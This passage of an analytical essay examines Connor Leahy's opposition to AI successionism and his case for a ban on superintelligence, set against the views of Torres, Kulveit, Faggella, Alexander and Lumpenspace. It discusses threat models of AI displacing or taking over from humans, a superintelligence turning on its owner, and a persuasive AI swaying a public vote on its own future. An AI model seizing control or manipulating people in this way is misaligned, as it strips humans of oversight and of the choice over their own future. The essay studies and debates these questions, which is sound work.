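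Amodei is Leahy's example of a utopist. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes a future in which AI helps defeat most diseases and perhaps double the human lifespan. But he runs a company that relies on Amazon, and the entente strategy aims at power, though for democracies. He may want power for the sake of utopia. If so, he differs from Big Tech in what he would do after winning, which nobody can observe yet.

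### Utopia for whom?

The Compendium describes utopists as people who want a good future for humanity, but Torres would ask who will live in that future. In October 2026, Torres argued that the term "AI successionism" makes readers overlook people who reject succession by AI but still want posthumans to replace us. Torres divides the programme into two steps: creating or becoming a posthuman species, and then letting that species replace humanity.

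This objection also applies to the "zealot" label, because the label covers only those who want AI itself to take over. Torres's examples include Amodei, who has written that digital copies of human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", while warning that this carries risks. The quotation is some evidence that Amodei accepts the first step, but it doesn't show that he privately thinks our species should die out. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say so publicly.

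Leahy would have trouble passing Torres's test, because the future he described to Hotz allowed for cyborgs and transhumanists. That sounds like coexistence, which Torres thinks would not last. Torres also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI will kill everyone, because he once wondered whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. A category that contains both Yudkowsky and Altman is little help in working out who is driving the race, though it is more useful for deciding whose plans for the distant future to trust.

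### Sorting people by what they predict

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), which Compendium authors Alfour and Miotti helped to write, classifies experts by their predictions and avoids guessing at their motives. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence keeps control of it and becomes strong enough to neutralise every opponent. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control and dies out or is permanently powerless. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much or even nearly all human work, but states and the economy carry on. "Replacement" here refers to workers, so adherents of this doctrine expect humanity to survive.

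Under this scheme, Sutton's prediction is close to Leahy's. Both think machines could displace humans altogether, but they disagree about whether that would be acceptable. Amodei appears under all three headings. The Compendium cites his essay on the benefits of AI for the replacement doctrine and his writing on export controls for the dominance doctrine. Its discussion of extinction lists his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of disaster, which includes deliberate misuse. The Compendium acknowledges that its categories overlap and that many experts hedge. But Amodei's views need not be inconsistent, since a sensible forecaster can give some probability to each outcome.

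Predictions have the advantage that events can prove them wrong, but motives still matter because they affect how people will respond to the evidence. Proof that nobody could control a superintelligence ought to stop an honest utopist, who wants people to be around to enjoy utopia. It might not stop Page, who thought people should stop restraining digital minds and let the best minds win, according to the Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

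### Does ideology drive the race or excuse it?

Kulveit's theory gives a reason to doubt that ideology drives the race. He looks at why successionist ideas might spread and sets aside whether they are true. Most people advancing AI know the basic argument that it is dangerous, he writes, and almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. Many also feel sad about becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side. They therefore want to believe that AI developers are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. People keep recombining old ideas, and the combinations that relieve this tension catch on. One of his examples is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that he was "not as alarmed as many" because he saw future machines as our progeny.

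If this is right, many people believe in the race because they are already in it. The theory fits utopists even better than zealots, because Kulveit thinks the excuse about the good guys is the more common one.

The order of events suggests that ideology came first for the founders. *Timeline of the AGI Movement* traces the AGI companies to mailing lists of the 1990s, where a small group of enthusiasts discussed superhuman AI long before there was much money in it. Shane Legg took part in one of these lists and co-founded DeepMind in 2010. The timeline draws partly on The Compendium, so it is not independent support. But Torres, who is no ally of the AI safety movement, also writes that building AGI "was initially about utopia rather than profit", and that profit became a significant driver later (quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break*, 2025).

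Someone who joined a rich laboratory in 2024 may instead have taken the job first and formed the belief afterward. Leahy suggested another explanation, that people who worry enough about AI leave the companies or never join. He compared the ones who stay to an oil executive who doubts climate change. The executive's opinion is not evidence about the climate, because he would not have the job if he thought otherwise. A survey of what employees believed before they took the job could help separate these explanations, but Kulveit has no such data.

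Leahy's remarks about selection are in some tension with The Compendium's emphasis on ideology. He said that most bad things happen because of systems and incentives, not evil people, and that when someone drops out of the race, a person who cares less about the danger enters. If he is right, the race could now continue without the utopists, even if they started it, and winning the argument against their ideology would not be enough to stop it.

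A reader objected that Kulveit could have written much the same essay about AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about the spread of beliefs in AI doom. Campaigners against AGI can also see themselves as heroes on the right side of history, but that doesn't make them right or wrong about the danger.

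### Who should decide?

Leahy made one objection in the interview that doesn't depend on anybody's motives. Docker asked him whether humanity should never build AGI. Leahy answered that humanity should decide this democratically and that the decision was not his. He wanted a vote and respect for his human rights. But if he wanted a particular world and other people did not, he would have no right to force it on them by building AGI first. He called doing so "morally evil", or very close to it.

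This objection to succession is moral rather than factual. It applies to Amodei's utopia as much as to Page's digital minds, because in both cases a few people would be choosing for everyone. Leahy had not put it this way to Hotz.

The principle could also count against Leahy, because it seems to allow a majority to vote to hand the future to machines, unless the human rights he wants respected include a right to go on living in a human world. Kulveit accepts that a wiser humanity might one day choose a handover. But he thinks that most people today want their children to inherit the future, and that anyone who wanted succession now would therefore have to use force or trickery.

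## The worthy successor idea and the campaign for a ban, 2025 and 2026

On 10 January 2025, Faggella released a 105-minute interview with Leahy on his podcast, The Trajectory. Faggella uses the podcast to ask what should come after humanity and how people could create a worthy successor, but he put Leahy in a separate series about governing AGI. On the episode page, he lists four questions for that series: how important AGI governance is now, what it should attempt to do, what it might look like in practice, and what innovators and regulators should do now. None of these requires a guest to say whether humanity should have a successor.

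Faggella called the episode "Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race". His previous guest, Miotti, discussed "a human-first AI future", and his next, Yudkowsky, discussed improving humans as a safer route to AGI. Someone who hopes for a worthy successor has good reason to talk to people who want to stop the race, because racing is a poor way to create one. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander writes that the AIs he would be comfortable ceding the future to "won't appear by default". He thinks making a successor to be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one people could trust to decide humanity's fate.

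Faggella and Leahy could therefore support the same restrictions for decades. They would disagree if somebody built a machine that met Faggella's conditions. Faggella would then have a reason to hand the future over to it, whereas Leahy had told Docker two months earlier that such a decision belongs to humanity as a whole.

### A humanist future

In June 2025, Leahy went on The Great Simplification, Nate Hagens's podcast about ecological and economic problems, and described the future he wants. He said that things end badly for people who cannot control something smarter than they are. Hagens suggested that a machine wiser and kinder than himself might be an exception. Leahy agreed that this was "totally possible", but said that nobody knows how to make a computer wise and hardly anyone is trying. He thought it could work if the greatest mathematicians and philosophers spent generations on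 it, with unlimited funding and international oversight. So he does not think that trying to make a good superintelligence would always be wrong.

He wanted "a humanist future, like a future for humans that we like", but would not commit to any particular utopia, only to a process by which people get better at morals, build better institutions and learn to coordinate as a species. One sign of success would be that people were confident, every year, that the next would be better. That is a weak test, since a population that machines kept comfortable and entertained might pass it.

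When Hagens asked what he cared about most, Leahy said, "I just want everyone to be okay," and added that he did not mean maximising happiness. He strongly disagreed with people who decide against having children because of AI. He said that if we don't have kids, love them, eat good food and have fun, we have already lost what we are fighting for.

In *The AI Doomers*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast The Last Invention, Leahy says he was an accelerationist between about 16 and 19, and compares this to an emo phase. He planned to figure out intelligence, build it and use it to cure all diseases. He changed his mind after reading a blog post in which Yudkowsky argued that something super smart would probably be hard to control. Yudkowsky had himself been an extreme accelerationist as a teenager, when he belonged to the Extropians, a group of futurists who hoped that technology would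 conquer death. The argument that changed Leahy's mind was about control, and he does not describe any moment when he decided that humans deserve to stay in charge.

He spoke more harshly about the AI companies in a German interview, Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* ("AI researcher sounds the alarm"). He must have recorded it in 2026, not in October 2025 as listed online, because he discusses Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which came out that year. In the English translation, he says that many people at the companies are transhumanists who "want humans to be replaced or improved" and hold this view like a religion.

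Amodei took the title of his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* from a 1967 poem in which people return to nature while machines watch over them. The interviewer asked Leahy whether the companies want humanity to end up in a kind of zoo. Leahy answered that people who say such things are either transhumanists, who want to leave humanity behind, or nihilists, who don't care whether AI kills everyone as long as they get more money. He left it to others to decide who belongs in which group.

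Leahy has had dinner with Amodei and spoken with Altman many times, so he is worth listening to on this. But "replaced or improved" covers two very different wishes. Someone who wants to cure ageing wants to improve humans, and Leahy wanted something close to that as a teenager. In late 2024 he called the successionists a relatively small camp. Unless he has changed his mind, most of the "many" must want to improve humans. The exact wording is also the translator's, so it is weak evidence of what he meant.

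### The case for a ban

Leahy could argue for a ban on superintelligence because of the danger of extinction, or because of the principle he gave Docker, that nobody may force a future on everyone else. Under that principle, it doesn't matter whether a successor would be better than humanity, because even building a perfect machine would not give its builders the authority to put it in charge. A ban would at least stop them from acting without that authority.

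Leahy's main argument is the risk of extinction. He told Hagens that he would put the chance at 50 to 80 per cent that humans will be extinct or largely extinct within 50 years if people do nothing. He told Everlast AI that once a superintelligence exists, it is too late. He argued that the law must forbid even the attempt to build one, as it does with atomic bombs, and that countries must be able to check that the others are complying. He said that withdrawing a finished model from the market would not be enough, because the company could still have it on a private server.

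An episode of The Last Invention paired Leahy with Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. Their case for a ban there also rests on extinction. They compare building superintelligence to brewing explosives in a backyard, which is illegal because you might blow up the neighbours. By August 2026 Leahy was saying that superintelligence is "an adversary" rather than a weapon or a tool, and that it would destroy any nation that built it, according to Ashby (2026), in *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*. A person could accept all of this just because they want to live, without having any view on whether humans ought to rule the world.

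But Leahy also appeals to consent. He told Hagens that if 90 per cent of the world said "just let it rip", he would disagree, but would find going ahead much more morally acceptable. Instead, he said, a very small group is taking the risk against everyone's wishes, and the law should stop them. Public approval is part of what he means by solving alignment. He would call a solution good enough if a poll of the whole world found that nearly everyone was all right with it.

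Leahy made a broader version of the argument to Modern CTO in 2026. He said companies have taken over how people date and talk to their friends. He was open to culture changing, but asked, "did we endorse that?" He considers AI the most acute case. In July 2026 he told the journalist Robert Wright that the problem is "political not technical" and that "individual private people at companies" should not be making such decisions.

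Leahy connects consent to a ban, but he is mainly concerned with consent to a risk of death. He has not clearly argued that the ban should apply even to a safe and wise machine. He came closest when he told Hagens that no person or group, "or even ethical principle", should have full power over the world. Taken literally, that rules out Faggella's successor, however worthy, but Leahy was talking about people who hope to rule the world by giving orders to a superintelligence.

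Everlast AI's interviewer asked Leahy why losing control would be bad in itself. Leahy compared it to tyranny. He said life under a dictator could be okay if the dictator were nice, but that he would be careful about saying so. He then returned to arguing that the AI would not be nice, because it has no emotions and does not love us. He did not pursue the case of the nice dictator, which matters most for the worthy successor idea.

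His evidence about what people want is also weaker than he suggests. He told Hagens that the reaction is "universally bad" when people hear that "some guys in San Francisco" are building things smarter than humans that they don't really know how to control. Almost any technology would poll badly if described that way, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned a cure for cancer. Still, if the consent argument is right, the builders are the ones who need majority support, and they have not asked for it.

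A ban would also give power to whoever enforces it. Everlast AI's interviewer worried that regulation would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Leahy replied that the referee must not also be a player, so oversight has to be democratic. He admitted that Western democracies may be too weak to provide it and said that people should have spent the last 50 years strengthening them. Leahy thinks giving everyone a superintelligence would be no better, because any superintelligence would turn on its owner. His argument addresses proposals to spread the technology widely, but it doesn't resolve fears about the state that would enforce the ban.

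### Speciesism

Putting humans first is still open to the charge Page made against Musk, and Leahy does not answer it in these interviews. He asks Hagens who would win if a more intelligent species wanted our resources, but that question is about power, not about whose lives matter more.

Alexander gives a better reply. He imagines that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams of their own. He asks whether people should stop them with a computer virus if they could, and bets that even Page would side with the humans. He adds that it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He argues that the rights to life, liberty and property matter more than which side is more advanced, and that aliens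 who would violate them are "not as superior to us as they think".

This shows that people may defend themselves without claiming to be worth more than their attackers. But the argument applies only to replacement by force, and Alexander says he would be most willing to accept AIs that did not use force. Leahy expects at least the early stages to be peaceful. He told Hagens that companies will deliberately put AIs in charge because an AI will make a better chief executive, and that politicians will take an AI's advice because it is smarter than their advisers. AIs might then replace humans without anyone breaking a law.

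Leahy's question to Modern CTO is more useful against that kind of replacement. Each company that hires an AI makes its own choice, but nobody chooses a world where humans have no economic or political power. People can object to that result even if they can't point to a moment when someone wronged them.

Other opponents of succession say that people may keep their place in the world simply because it is theirs, without having to prove that they are its best possible occupants. Critics reply that AI developers could say the same about their projects, and that a powerful AI could say it about the whole galaxy. This reply succeeds if the claim has no limits, but a right to keep what you have doesn't include a right to take what belongs to others, and someone who builds a machine that could displace everybody risks far more than their own property.

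### Wise machines and conscious ones

Another defence of succession is that a superintelligence would be too wise to harm humans. Everlast AI asked Leahy about Schmidhuber's version of this argument, which compares humans to ants that nobody would kill out of malice. Leahy agreed that people don't kill ants out of malice, but said that if they want to build a parking lot and there are ants in the way, "tough luck". He added that an AI would have more reason to get rid of humans because they have atomic bombs.

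He had already told Hagens it was "nonsense" to think that enough intelligence makes you peaceful. In his view, most people are kind to those around them because evolution gave them emotions that helped them live in tribes. He thinks sociopaths lack some of those emotions rather than having an extra gene for evil, and that an AI could be just as intelligent without any of them.

An accelerationist known as Lumpenspace defended a more careful version in a 2026 episode of Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates, *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*. He thinks there is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that no biological humans will exist, probably within two generations, and he is fine with that. He does not promise that the successors will be moral by our standards, and says that what they create might even look horrible to us. But he is confident that it will have value, because he thinks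 intelligent beings come to want more intelligence, and any that pursue something else will lose to those that pursue intelligence. He says an AI won't fill the universe with paperclips, because "it's boring".

The conclusion doesn't follow, because competition may favour minds that seek intelligence but does not determine what they will use it for. As Leahy told Hotz, intelligence helps with most goals, including making paperclips. Shapira calls himself a transhumanist and is open to a worthy successor without human genes, but he complains that people like Lumpenspace "open the door too wide" and end up endorsing whatever conquers everything in the next couple of decades.

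If the successors were conscious, they would have moral claims. Humans who stayed in control could then cause suffering on an enormous scale by treating digital minds as badly as people have often treated animals. A ban on superintelligence would not settle how to treat the less capable AIs that companies kept making, and Leahy thinks people's access to systems like ChatGPT is probably important. He told Everlast AI flatly that a superintelligence would have no emotions, which is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same interview that people know "almost nothing" about what happens inside AIs.

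His argument doesn't need the claim, though, because a being whose suffering counts isn't automatically entitled to run the world. Parents owe young children a great deal without owing them the vote, and a country can owe refugees safety without giving them control of the government.

Leahy also told Everlast AI about a friend, a top AI safety researcher, who had stopped working on controlling superintelligence. The friend had come to believe that Anthropic's Claude has true goodness in it, and that people could let it control the world if they created a Buddhist-inspired religion for AI. Leahy offered this as an example of "AI psychosis", in which people fall in love with an AI or lose touch with reality.

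Calling the friend's belief psychosis does not refute it. A sane person could spend years with a kind and intelligent machine and conclude that it should be in charge, but the machine would have had those years to influence that conclusion. Leahy says that even GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is weak by current standards, strongly influenced thousands of people, though he doubts that it was acting strategically. When OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025, users campaigned to keep it, and the company briefly reversed its decision.

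This is a problem for Leahy's 90 per cent, because a superintelligence that was good at persuasion might easily win such a vote. The result would then be poor evidence of what people had wanted before it began talking to them. Anyone who takes consent seriously therefore has a reason to hold the vote before building the superintelligence. Leahy does not make this argument, but it supports the ban he wants better than his polls do.

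### Change and frozen values

Humanity will change even if no one builds a superintelligence. Someone who rejects successionism may still feel no closer to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, if neither seems likely to share their values. Some people want deep changes. In September 2026, in the 34th episode of Faggella's Worthy Successor series, the philosopher David Pearce argued that humanity's overriding duty is to phase out the biology of suffering throughout the living world. Humans without that biology might be very unlike us.

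Leahy can accept most of this, because he told Hagens that he was not committed to any particular way of life. He cares about whether people choose the changes as they go. By that standard, villagers have no complaint if their grandchildren come to speak a different language, but they do if an army empties and resettles their village.

Alexander doubts that people will merge with AI by default, though merging might seem to let them change without being replaced. He points out that surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants that, and merging with an AI would mean rewiring nearly every part of the brain. He also expects any advantage from merging to be brief. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

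Lumpenspace's best argument is that people who put humans first would freeze today's values. He is glad that the australopithecines, early relatives of modern humans, did not align us with their values, because the world would have more murder and no art. A modern city would have terrified them. He thinks it would be just as mean for us to hobble a being capable of greater beauty so that we can understand it.

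Shapira replied that values can change to some degree without being lost. He guesses that at least 20 per cent of humans who have ever lived, given a full description of modern life, would dislike parts of it but think we were doing pretty well. That would leave up to 80 per cent who disapproved. Lumpenspace thought most would be horrified, and said that anyone who expects superintelligence to be as far above us as we are above ants should consider what much earlier creatures would think of us. Shapira answered that, unlike us, such creatures could not think about the distant future at all.

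A simpler problem with the argument is that any winner, even a cruel one, would be glad that nobody had stopped it. Our own gladness that nobody stopped us is therefore no evidence that the change was good, and it gave the australopithecines no reason to welcome creatures that would have wiped them out.

Leahy says he does not want to freeze anything. The process he described to Hagens is meant to improve people's values. He expects a ban to hold for 20 years at most, because he thinks someone will eventually work out how to build AGI on a laptop, and he did not say that people would be ready when the ban failed. When Hagens asked what he would do with a magic wand, he said he would summon a textbook from the future with the solutions to alignment, coordination and all of moral philosophy, in a format simple enough for him to understand.
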